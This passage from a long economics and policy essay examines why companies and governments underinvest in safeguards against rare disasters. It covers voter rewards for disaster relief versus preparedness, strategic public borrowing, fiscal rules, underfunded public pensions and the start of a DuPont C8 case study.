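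Profits and share prices are a poor test of safeguards against rare losses, though. Suppose 100 companies that each earn $500m a year all skip the $10m safeguard from the earlier example. Their combined profits rise by $1bn that year. If the failures come ten years later, about five of the companies lose $400m each, or $2bn in total. Ignoring interest, the net cost is $1bn out of ten years' profits of $500bn, or 0.2%, which is too small to detect in national figures. Comparing the companies with one another would be misleading, because 95 of the 100 made more money by skipping the safeguard.

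Kaplan's argument about private equity also works less well here. A fund that bought a neglected utility and restored its inspections would pay for them every year. When it sold the utility, it could point to a lack of fires, but the owner of a utility that had skipped inspections and been lucky could usually do the same. Unless buyers could tell the two utilities apart, they would pay no more for the one that had been inspected.

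Losing 0.2% of profits may not matter much to shareholders, but the loss to society could be much larger because it includes harm to outsiders. This is partly Roe's point about externalities, and it means that a longer horizon alone would not fix the problem.

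## Disaster prevention: what voters reward and what officials fund

When a company skips an inspection, much of the harm can fall on people who have no say over its managers. A government that puts off building a levee mostly harms its own voters, who would pay for the levee, live behind it and can vote the government out at the next election. Harm to outsiders, limited liability and competition therefore explain much less of governments' neglect of disaster prevention than of companies' neglect of safety. Delay could still explain much of the governments' neglect, because elections come every few years and a serious flood may be decades away.

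### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 counties from 1988 to 2004. They counted relief and preparedness spending over the three years before each election. Relief follows a disaster and is mostly direct payments, such as compensation for farmers who lost crops. Preparedness comes beforehand and includes flood control works, emergency planning and grants to make buildings safer. The study measured changes within each county, allowing for national swings, recent disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

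Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote for the president's party. On average, the party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The estimate was slightly negative, and the top of its margin of error was at most about a sixth of the effect of relief.

An official who wanted votes would have favoured relief over preparedness, as the federal government did. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness. The table shows spending per person over the three years before each election. It excludes grants to fire departments, which grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001 and went mostly towards preparing for terrorism.

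| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $0.28 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $0.03 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $0.05 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $0.01 |

Counties also received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending shows no such pattern, which makes sense if officials did not expect it to win votes.

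### How $1 of preparedness becomes $15

Low spending on preparedness is a problem only if preparedness works. To test whether it does, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1% more spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, and converted this estimate into dollars.

- Damage averaged $47.0bn per cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4m.
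- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670m, so 1% more costs $6.7m.
- Each extra dollar therefore prevents $49.4m/$6.7m, or $7.37, of damage in one cycle.

A levee keeps working after that, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that protection loses 6% of its effect each year. Over four years, these two rates divide the value of the saving by 1.17 × 1.26, or 1.474. The total is

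7.37/1.474 + 7.37/1.474² + … = 7.37/(1.474 − 1) ≈ $15.5

Healy and Malhotra round slightly differently and report about $15.

This figure is rough. The standard error alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The 6% comes from research on manufacturing equipment, which may wear out faster or slower than a levee. The calculation also applies the percentage saving to all the damage in the country, although about two-thirds of the county records show no preparedness spending in a given cycle, and a 1% increase on zero is still zero. This probably makes the estimate too high, while leaving out deaths and injuries pushes it down. Healy and Malhotra add that the next dollar would do less good than the average one if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

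Preparedness still looks well worth the money on more cautious estimates. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a return of $4 to $15 for each dollar spent, though the $15 figure may just be Healy and Malhotra's estimate.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that delay is the main problem. About $5 of the $15 in prevented damage falls within the first four-year cycle, so an official who ignored everything after that should still have been willing to spend the $1.

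### Whether delay explains the missing votes

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, meaning that voters won't reward spending on a disaster that has not happened yet. This is a narrower claim than saying that voters forget quickly or care only about the present. They tested several possible reasons why voters don't reward this spending, and most of the results are evidence against delay as the cause.

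Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term than for longer ones. They rewarded relief about equally whether the researchers counted three years of it or only the year before the election. Larger preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, earned no more credit than small ones.

These tests are less decisive than they look. A president can finish a levee in two years, well within one term, but the flood it stops may not come for 30 years. The result for relief shows that voters remember money they have already received, but it is little evidence of how they value protection they haven't needed yet.

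Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. They did not reward relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, even though it also came soon after the disaster. Almost all preparedness spending is for shared purposes too, with only 0.4% going to individuals, and voters did not reward it either. The big difference in the data is between payments to individuals and spending on public services, and delay may have little to do with it.

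### Rational voters who re-elect officials they know are underspending

Voters might also have good reasons to withhold support for prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't, and in which prevention costs money well before it brings benefits. The model's fully rational voters are certain that officials spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an official who spent more.

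A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of every 100 officials want to protect the public and 20 want contracts for their friends. Voters can't tell which kind an official is, and any challenger has the same 80% chance of being public-spirited. Any official can spend $10m on flood protection, which would prevent $20m of damage under a public-spirited official and none under a self-serving one. No flood will come before the election, so voters will see how much was spent but not whether the protection works.

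Suppose voters expect half of the self-serving officials to spend the money, because the contracts are worth the risk of losing office, but only a tenth of the public-spirited ones, because most of those would rather stay in office and do good in other ways. Then 18 of 100 officials spend the money, ten of them self-serving and eight public-spirited. An official who has spent it has a 44% chance of being public-spirited, while a challenger has an 80% chance, so voters choose the challenger. Of the 82 officials who do not spend it, 72 (88%) are public-spirited, so voters keep them.

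Voters know that those 72 officials could each have turned $10m into $20m. Replacing them would not help, because a new official would face the same suspicion and make the same choice. The public-spirited officials hold back because they would lose their jobs if they spent the money, not because they are short-sighted.

Delay matters here because it keeps voters from seeing the result before the election. If a flood came earlier, voters could see whether the levee was there and whether it held, and the self-serving officials would gain nothing by pretending. An audit that voters trusted could have the same effect. Investors in Stein's model of managers face a similar problem because they see a cost but cannot tell what it bought.

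The model means that election returns alone cannot show that voters are short-sighted, because voters who cared a great deal about the future could also produce the pattern that Healy and Malhotra found. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) makes a related argument about disasters themselves. A flood gives voters a chance to learn about an incumbent, so their votes may shift afterward even if they don't blame anyone for the weather.

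More sophisticated voters may even get worse decisions. *To Act or not to Act* (2020) models an incumbent who may know more than the public and is deciding whether to act against a threat. A competent incumbent uses what he or she knows when voters judge only the outcome, but ignores it when they also infer competence from the decision itself, presumably because looking competent then matters more than being right.

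### What people say they want

Survey evidence suggests that voters do not dislike prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said government should put prevention ahead of relief and 20% said the opposite. Prevention had a clear majority even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

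People can support prevention without caring much about it, so the researchers tested how strongly respondents held their views. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Later, the researchers gave respondents ten arguments for prioritizing relief. Support for prevention slipped, but by about as much as support for relief did after nine arguments for prioritizing prevention.

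They also asked about a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In one version, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention. In the other, the governor had refused to spend more on prevention, to avoid those tax rises and cuts. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher when the governor had spent the money. When the spending was for relief instead, the difference was only 1.5 points.

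This finding fits poorly with Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters would punish such a governor. Respondents were also lukewarm about the argument that officials might misspend prevention money. But the question told them that the money had gone to prevention, which a suspicious voter in the model doubts. The survey also defined prevention as spending ahead to prevent a future disaster, which makes prevention sound as if it always works.

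Real votes on prevention are rarer. Gilens and colleagues found 12 statewide ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of them on general election ballots, and voters approved 82% of those, compared with 75% of all such measures over a similar period. With only 11 votes, the gap is less than one measure, so the safest conclusion is that prevention measures pass about as often as others. Legislatures also choose what to put on the ballot and when, and probably avoid measures they expect to lose.

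Several of the measures also raised the money by selling bonds, which leaves much of the cost to later taxpayers. The votes show that people will approve prevention when the ballot describes it, but not how much they would pay for it right away.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100m between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. But from 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the total.

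Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain public opposition to preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues read the same 48% as a sign of public support. The second reading seems better, though a respondent with no opinion might also have split the money evenly. Another question suggests that people thought about what they were buying. It described a dam that would cut flood damage by $20m on a river that floods once every ten years, and randomly set the price at $2m, $8m or $14m. Across the range of prices, more than 60% of respondents were in favour, according to Gilens and colleagues. Support changed with the price and, in a separate experiment, with information about how well the protection would work.

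People who described themselves as more patient also gave more to preparedness and were keener on protective works such as the dam. This is the clearest sign in these surveys that delay itself lowers support for a safeguard, though it is only a correlation. Any such effect was too weak to turn most people against preparedness.

### What a disaster changes

If people neglect safeguards because nothing has gone wrong lately, as in Erev's experiments, a disaster should raise their support for prevention. *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* derives a similar prediction from honest disagreement about risk. In its model, groups who disagree about the chance of a disaster can demand up to 40% less public prevention than they would if they agreed, mostly because private insurance replaces it. Support jumps when a disaster strikes, so governments may adopt expensive protection only afterwards.

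In January 2005, experts called the levees of California's Central Valley a ticking time bomb, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1bn for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from it directly.

Public concern about disaster protection may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed one answer instead of two, so the real drop was smaller than it looks, but probably still large.

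Ordinary disasters seem to change much less. Healy and Malhotra found no significant rise in preparedness spending after a county suffered damage. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that Bechtel and Mannino were surprised to find that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing to pay for preparedness. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, in The Journal of Politics, reports that direct exposure to Germany's 2021 floods had a negligible effect on concern about the climate, based on responses from more than 600,000 people. Concern about the climate is a loose proxy for wanting a better flood wall, but this result is consistent with the other two. Experience may matter mainly when a disaster is big enough to dominate the news.

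### What officials think voters want

If most voters favour prevention, officials are passing up a popular policy. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents who learned what their state spent wanted it to spend about six times as much on each. Legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness, but said they would respond less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

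Gilens and colleagues go further and say that the legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. Better polling could correct that mistake, but it would not help with legislators who already know that voters like preparedness and discount it because they have never seen anyone win an election on it. On Healy and Malhotra's evidence, those legislators would be right to doubt that preparedness brings in votes.

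Electoral incentives do not explain everything officials do. In 2025 the US federal government suspended money for mitigation, but it also stalled payments from its main disaster fund and delayed emergency help (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A government that simply chased votes would have protected relief. The Daily Climate's *Trump administration scales back FEMA mitigation funds as extreme floods rise* reports that the administration denied mitigation money in 16 of 18 disaster declarations, and that 20 states sued over the loss of a programme that included $1bn for flood control.

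### Why popular spending might win no votes

The surveys and the election returns conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what a governor had spent and what it had cost, which few voters in a real election know. Federal preparedness spending came to less than a dollar per person a year, and preventing a flood attracts little publicity. A farmer who receives a relief cheque, however, knows about relief spending firsthand.

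Voters also may not see preparedness as the government's job. In *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, Wehde and Nowlin found that residents of the US South Atlantic and Gulf coasts assigned governments only limited responsibility for preparing for hurricanes. A voter with this view might be pleased with a new sea wall without crediting anyone in office for it.

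Publicity may make voters more likely to reward prevention. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1m and brought in local businesses and community leaders to help plan the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote held up about 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the government chose the communities and they may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

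*Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025), a newer and even more encouraging study, examined a Mexico City programme that helped poorer households cope with water shortages. In both presidential and gubernatorial elections, the party responsible won more votes in neighbourhoods that received the programme than in similar ones that did not. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez think this happened partly because households came to rely less on poor sources of water. The study shows that voters can reward protection they can see, but it is an imperfect test of whether they reward delayed benefits, because the help went to particular homes and some of the benefit came quickly.

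In California, by contrast, the state temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas at risk of wildfire, and incumbents gained no votes on average. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* finds modest gains where few people had lost their insurance before, and none where such losses were chronic. A ban of this kind keeps people insured without making a fire less likely, so it is at best loosely related to prevention. But residents almost certainly noticed it, which suggests that a visible policy does not always win votes. Voters may also want to believe that the policy will last as long as the risk does.

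### What would settle it

Researchers could test these explanations by giving randomly chosen voters different information before a real election. Some would learn which official had funded a local flood project. Others would also learn that an independent auditor had confirmed the work. If ignorance is the problem, the first message alone should win the official votes. If voters distrust officials' motives, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, the official should gain much more support from voters who also learn of the auditor's finding.

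To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers would need projects that were equally visible and equally valuable but began to protect people at different times, such as next year and in 15 years. If voters are impatient, support should fall as the wait grows, even when they know who paid for the project and trust the work. Researchers could easily vary the wait in a survey, but only election returns would show whether the wait changes votes.

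Such an experiment would be expensive, since a message about a levee might change very few votes. The recent federal cuts may offer a cheaper test. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* notes that the cuts leave state and local governments with more of the cost, and some of those governments will replace the lost money while others won't. A governor who raises a state tax for flood defences is easier to identify than a federal agency that sends a grant. If voters in states that raise such a tax still give no credit for prevention, it will be much harder to argue that they just don't know who paid for it.

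## Public debt and pensions: bills left to successors

Public debt and, to a lesser extent, public pensions are the best-measured ways for officials to push a cost past their own term. A city that borrows $10m signs a contract stating how much it owes and when, but it can put off building a levee without recording the omission in its accounts. Researchers can therefore see what each government left behind, and can compare governments that expected to stay in office with those that expected to lose.

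### Borrowing against a rival

A government that expects to lose the next election has a reason to borrow because it can spend the money and someone else has to repay it, though two well-known models suggest that the motive is more complicated.

Alesina and Tabellini (1987), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, model two parties that want to spend public money on different things, such as defence and welfare. Taxes do less economic damage when a government spreads them evenly over time, so in their model a government sure of staying in power would not borrow. A government that might lose power cannot control what its successor buys, but it can leave a debt that the successor has to honour.

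Here is a simplified version. The defence party is in power and expects revenue of $100bn in each of two terms. It can borrow without interest, gains less from each extra dollar of defence as spending rises, and gets nothing from welfare. If p is its chance of re-election, it chooses first-term spending g (in billions) to maximise

ln g + p × ln(200 − g), which gives g = 200/(1 + p).

A party certain of re-election spends $100bn and borrows nothing. With an 80% chance of re-election, it borrows about $11bn. With a 50% chance, it borrows about $33bn, which leaves the welfare party only $67bn to spend if it wins.

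The defence party gives the future less weight because it may not be re-elected, much as the manager in the first worked example did because of the chance of leaving the post. But the party still cares what happens after it leaves office. It would borrow nothing if its rival also wanted to spend the money on defence, however likely defeat was. It borrows because the two parties disagree about how to spend the money. In the full model, debt rises with both the gap between the parties and the risk of defeat.

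Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider parties that disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government that expects a higher-spending successor can cut taxes and leave a debt. The successor has to raise taxes to repay it, which makes further spending more costly, so it spends less than it would have liked. Low taxes followed by high ones are wasteful, so the conservative borrows more than usual only if it is "stubborn", meaning roughly that it cares more about holding spending down than about the waste. Alesina and Tabellini quote a 1987 New York Times passage that accused Ronald Reagan of secretly loving the deficit because it discouraged new spending on social welfare.

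By the same logic, a left-wing government that expects to lose should raise taxes and pay off debt, so that its successor has less reason to cut spending. Alesina and Tabellini's model predicts that such a government will borrow more. Pettersson Lidbom (2000) tested both predictions in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, using 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. The municipalities all held elections at the same time, every third year, and followed the same national rules. Right-wing governments certain to lose had about 15% more debt, or roughly $270 more a person, than right-wing governments certain to stay. Left-wing governments certain to lose had about 11% less debt than left-wing governments certain to stay.

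Nobody recorded how likely each government thought it was to lose, so Pettersson Lidbom estimated this from how often power had changed hands in the municipality. The estimate would mislead if municipalities where power changed hands often also had unusual debts for other reasons. But a second comparison, which followed each municipality over time, showed a similar pattern. Around elections, debt rose by 6% under right-wing governments that won and by 12% under those that lost. It rose by 7.2% under left-wing governments that won and by 1.5% under those that lost.

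A short horizon cannot easily explain the left-wing results. A government that stopped caring about costs once it left office would borrow more before a defeat, whatever its politics. These governments seem to have used their last years to influence what happened after they left office. The rise of 6% or 7% under governments that went on to win looks more like the result of an ordinary wish to hide costs until after the election.

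Earlier studies of American and international data had found no systematic sign of strategic borrowing. That is less surprising if the two political sides behave in opposite ways, because their effects would partly cancel out. Swedish municipalities where power often changed hands did not build up debt faster than others.

### Good and bad reasons for rising debt

Governments can also have good reasons to borrow. Debt lets them spread the cost of a war or a financial crisis over many years instead of raising taxes sharply during it. US government debt rose from 64% of GDP in 2007 to 90% in 2010, as the financial crisis reduced tax revenue and strengthened the case for stimulus. Government bonds give savers somewhere safe to put their money when private borrowers look risky. Borrowing to build a levee can also be fair, because some of the people it will protect have not moved there yet.

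Yared (2019), in *Rising Government Debt*, finds that the usual economic justifications explain some jumps in debt but not its long rise in advanced economies since the 1970s. The main problem for these justifications is population ageing. The share of people aged 65 and over in 22 advanced economies rose from 9.3% in 1960 to 18.5% in 2015, and governments could foresee this. A government that expects a large bill should pay down debt beforehand to avoid steep tax rises later. Most governments instead took on more debt, and the countries that aged fastest tended to borrow most. Between 1980 and 2015, each extra percentage point in the elderly share of the population was associated with about 12 extra percentage points of debt relative to GDP.

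Yared suggests that an ageing electorate might choose more debt because older voters may give less weight to the distant future. This is the closest parallel to a manager with a short horizon, though older voters may support bigger pensions simply because they would receive them.

Parties may also overspend because they share the bill. Suppose five parties represent equal groups of taxpayers, and one proposes a $100m project worth only $30m to its own supporters. Those supporters will repay $20m of the debt, so they gain $10m from the project. If every party reasons this way, all the taxpayers pay for projects that cost more than they are worth. The parties would face the same temptation if the whole bill were due next month, so the problem does not depend on delay.

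Yared's third explanation is strategic borrowing. Elections have become closer and far-left and far-right parties have gained votes, both of which should encourage borrowing in models like Alesina and Tabellini's. But many other things changed over those decades. Yared acknowledges that it is unclear whether the models can account for the size of the rise in debt, or why so much of the extra spending has gone to the old. The Swedish results are another reason to doubt that frequent changes of government explain much of the rise.

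### Whether fiscal rules bind

In all three explanations, a government wants to overspend now but would like later governments to be careful. Yared represents this with weights of 1 on the present year, βδ on the next and βδ² on the one after, where β and δ are both below 1. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95, a government values a dollar next year at about 67 cents. It values a dollar in two years at 95% of a dollar next year, so it plans to be careful from next year on. When next year arrives, the government values a dollar in the following year at only about 67 cents, and it puts off being careful again.

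Such a government might welcome a legal limit on its own future borrowing. In 1990, only seven countries had fiscal rules, such as caps on deficits or debt. By the end of 2024, 122 did, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025).

Between 2004 and 2024, these countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time. These excesses were not always illegal, since some rules allow exceptions in a crisis and others bind only at a future date. A country that exceeds its deficit limit by a typical 1.9% of GDP takes four or five years to bring the deficit back near its average, and a typical excess of debt remains after ten years. Fewer than 40% of countries have a mechanism for correcting a breach. More than two-thirds of those with rules changed them between 2020 and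 2024, and many loosened their targets.

A rule can still hold borrowing below what it would otherwise have been. Switzerland's debt rose from 13% of GDP in 1990 to 29% in 2003, when it adopted a fiscal rule, and fell to 20% by 2016. The US Congress capped some spending in 2011 and raised the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Neither case shows the effect of the rule itself, because voters who dislike debt may both demand a rule and elect governments that borrow less. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, 2018) combined 30 studies and found that rules appeared to restrain budgets. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the influence of voters' preferences and for the bias towards publishing positive results.

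The best evidence that fiscal rules can work comes from Italy. In 1999 the national government limited the deficits of all municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed the limits for those with fewer than 5,000 residents. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, compared municipalities just above and just below that size. Because mayors' salaries also jump at 5,000 residents, they measured how the gap in deficits between the two groups changed after 2001. Relaxing the rule raised annual deficits by about €20 a person, or 2% of the budget. The size of the estimated increase varies with which towns are included, but the estimates consistently show an increase.

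The towns freed from the rule mainly cut taxes, and their deficits grew only where the mayor could stand for re-election. Mayors seem to have borrowed to please voters before the next election, a motive that term limits removed. The voters' horizon therefore mattered as much as the mayor's. If only the mayor's had mattered, deficits should have grown most under mayors in their final term, who had the least time left in office and the least reason to care about the debt.

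Italian municipalities also faced stronger enforcement than most governments do. A town that broke the rule could lose the right to hire staff and 5% of its grants from the national government. A national government that breaks its own rule usually has nobody above it to impose such a penalty.

### Pensions that taxpayers cannot see

A government can also leave costs to its successors by paying its workers partly in promised pensions. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2014), in *Shrouded Costs of Government*, ask why American states and cities pay so much of their workers' compensation as pensions. In their model, two candidates compete by promising wages and pensions to public workers. Voters are rational, but many do not hear what a given candidate has promised. Workers hear more than taxpayers because they get information from their union as well as the news, and everyone finds pensions harder to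 follow than wages.

Suppose the local news tells 60% of all voters about the wage offers, and the union independently tells 60% of workers. Each source tells only half of the people it informs about wages about pensions as well.

| | Taxpayers who know | Workers who know | Workers' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage offers | 60% | 84% | 1.4 times |
| Pension offers | 30% | 51% | 1.7 times |

A candidate who proposed smaller pensions would lose votes among public workers and gain few among taxpayers, most of whom would never hear of the proposal. In the simplest version of the model, public workers' advantage in information gives them an equal advantage in living standards. There, they can spend 1.4 times as much as private workers during their careers and 1.7 times as much in retirement.

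The workers would prefer higher wages and smaller pensions. They cannot borrow against their pensions, so this mix would make them better off at no extra cost to taxpayers. Glaeser and Ponzetto cite Fitzpatrick's finding that Illinois teachers chose to keep cash rather than exchange it for extra pension benefits worth substantially more. The teachers may also just have been impatient, like the Indian loan officers who lost interest in a bonus three months away.

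Delay matters in this model mainly because it makes the cost of pensions harder to see. House buyers who expect high taxes will pay less for a house, so homeowners start paying for an unfunded pension as soon as buyers learn of it. If every voter were fully informed and nobody built new houses, the town would choose sensible pensions, even though everyone in the model leaves on retirement. House prices can give voters a reason to care about costs that fall due after they leave, as share prices can for managers, provided that buyers know about those costs. In San Diego, house prices fell relative to surrounding areas after a public announcement of unfunded pension liabilities. Buyers evidently cared about the liabilities and had previously underestimated them.

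Glaeser and Ponzetto compare two states that set local pensions centrally with two that leave more of the decisions to local governments. State politics gets more press coverage than local politics, so setting pensions centrally should help taxpayers notice a generous promise.

| State | Who decides | Average yearly benefit | What workers contribute from their pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | State | $21,500 | 9% for recent workers |
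| California | Local governments, within limits | $36,000 | 6% in one Los Angeles plan, for those who join at 25 |
| Ohio | State | $22,500 | 10% |
| Pennsylvania | Local governments | Under $21,000 | 4% in Pittsburgh |

California fits the theory well. The Los Angeles plan pays up to 100% of final pay after 42 years, while Massachusetts caps benefits at 80%. The comparison between Pennsylvania and Ohio is less clear. Pennsylvania's average benefit is slightly below Ohio's, and its Luzerne County plan is about as generous as Ohio's after subtracting workers' own contributions. Pittsburgh's plan looks generous mainly because its workers contribute so little. Ohio's public workers also do not receive Social Security, so their pensions have to replace it.

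Glaeser and Ponzetto conclude cautiously that central control seems to have lowered pensions in these cases. Four states are too few to show much, and the model would also have been consistent with the opposite result. Central control gives taxpayers more information, but it also gives public workers more votes, because those who live outside the city that employs them can still vote in state elections. The model does not predict which effect should be larger.

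### What an assumed return can hide

A state can require its towns to save for pensions in advance. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, this makes pensions smaller because workers pay part of the cost through their own taxes while still working. But the amount a town must save depends on what it expects its investments to earn.

If a town promises to pay $100 in 20 years and its pension fund will earn 7% a year, it must set aside 100/1.07^20, or $25.84, today. At 4% it must set aside $45.64. Assuming the higher return cuts the sum set aside by 43%. If the town saves $25.84 but earns only 4%, it will have about $57 when the $100 is due, and taxpayers at that time will have to pay the other $43.

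The longer the lag, the more the assumption matters.

| Years until payment | Needed today at 7% | Needed today at 4% | Reduction from assuming 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $71.30 | $82.19 | 13% |
| 20 | $25.84 | $45.64 | 43% |
| 40 | $6.68 | $20.83 | 68% |

There is a reasonable case for the higher rate because pension funds own shares, which have usually earned more than safe bonds over long periods. A fund that saves $45.64 may well end up with more than it needs. But the worker must get the $100 however the shares perform. California's Supreme Court has held since 1955 that a government cannot cut any part of an existing worker's pension without offering a comparable advantage. A high expected return is partly a reward for taking risk, and here future taxpayers take the risk. The lower rate therefore seems better for measuring what a town owes. An official who must balance this year's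 budget has a reason to prefer the higher rate, and may sincerely believe it is right.

In 2010, Robert Novy-Marx and Joshua Rauh argued that American states and localities had assumed optimistic returns and so understated their pension shortfalls by trillions of dollars. Their conclusions were still disputed when Glaeser and Ponzetto wrote, which supports the claim that taxpayers find pensions hard to judge.

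At that time, Massachusetts assumed a return of 8.25%, under which wealthy towns such as Wellesley and Lexington had more than 85% of the money they needed, while some poorer places had closer to 40%. If all of their promises fell due in 20 years, valuing them at 4% would reduce 85% to about 38%, and 40% to about 18%. Real promises fall due over many years, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the assumed return can affect how prudent a town appears.

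### How far a missing safeguard resembles a debt

A skipped inspection resembles a debt that a manager leaves to a successor, in that one person gets the benefit and another may bear the consequences. The phrase "safety debt" applies the same idea to AI companies. The comparison is flawed in several ways, the first being that a skipped inspection usually doesn't appear in the accounts as a debt would.

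Governments record their bonds, and pension funds publish at least an estimate of what they owe, but these records leave out a great deal. Yared cites an estimate that in 2012 the US government's future Social Security and Medicare obligations were 4.8 times its recorded debt. People can at least dispute that figure, because the promises are written into law. By contrast, when PG&E skipped an inspection, its accounts did not record the missing work and showed a saving, which the finance department printed in green.

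A bond also has a repayment date, and a pension fund knows roughly when its members will retire. A company that skips a safeguard usually does not know when the failure will come, or whether it will come at all. In the earlier example of 100 companies that skipped a safeguard, the later managers of 95 inherited no bill, whereas a finance minister who borrows $10m knows that the money is owed. This uncertainty probably makes skipping a safeguard more tempting than borrowing, and harder for a successor to complain about.

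Investors trade government bonds every day, and the price can be a sign to voters that a government has borrowed too much. House prices are sometimes a similar sign that it owes too much in pensions. Nobody trades the risk from a worn hook, so the closest substitute for a market price is an insurer's premium, such as the premium on the surety bonds that Texas required from oil and gas drillers.

Debt and missing safeguards also differ in how a successor can correct them. A government with too much debt can raise taxes, cut spending or borrow again to spread the repayments, but it has to pay the whole sum unless it defaults. A missing safeguard is often much cheaper to fix before a failure, as PG&E's hook was, but no payment afterwards can undo the deaths.

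The strategic models of debt apply least well to safeguards. A government may borrow to restrain a rival's spending, but a plant manager has little reason to skip inspections to restrain the next manager. Numerical limits on debt are also hard to transfer, because a company has no agreed total of missing safeguards to cap.

The case for recording liabilities does apply to safeguards. San Diego's house buyers reacted when they learned what the city owed, and a utility's investors might react to a published list of overdue inspections and their due dates. Required contributions, such as a yearly payment into a fund for each overdue inspection, could help in the same way as the Texas bonds, by making neglect expensive immediately.

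Someone other than the company would need to choose the assumptions for such a fund. A company estimating its own risk would have even more room than a pension board to choose a convenient number, and it might take decades to prove the estimate wrong. Even among countries with fiscal rules, most still have no independent council to check the government's forecasts, and few of those with a council are required to use its forecasts in the budget.

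## Investigations of four industrial failures

Lawsuits and official inquiries can uncover what managers knew, what a safeguard would have cost and why the company did without it. For DuPont, PG&E, Boeing and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the records are good enough to ask whether the owners would have wanted the safeguard.

### DuPont and the chemical C8

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, which it also called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents that came out in court.

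They focus on a meeting in May 1984. DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic, and its employees had just found it in local tap water. The heads of nine business units could stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run, a total that Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8m in 1984 dollars. They put the harm to 70,000 local people at $369m, counting only medical costs and deaths from six diseases. The incinerator would have been worth its cost to society if it had prevented just over 5% of that harm. It could not have prevented all of it, because the chemical was already in the water.

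Whether it was worth the cost to shareholders depends on what DuPont could expect to pay for polluting. The table shows the main payments up to 2017, discounted at 9.8% a year, the rate on US Treasury bills in 1984.

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| Settlement over drinking water | 2005 | $107m | $15m |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350m | $49m |
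| Federal settlement for withholding information | 2005 | $16.5m | $2m |
| Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | 2017 | $670m | $31m |
| Total | | $1,144m | $97m |

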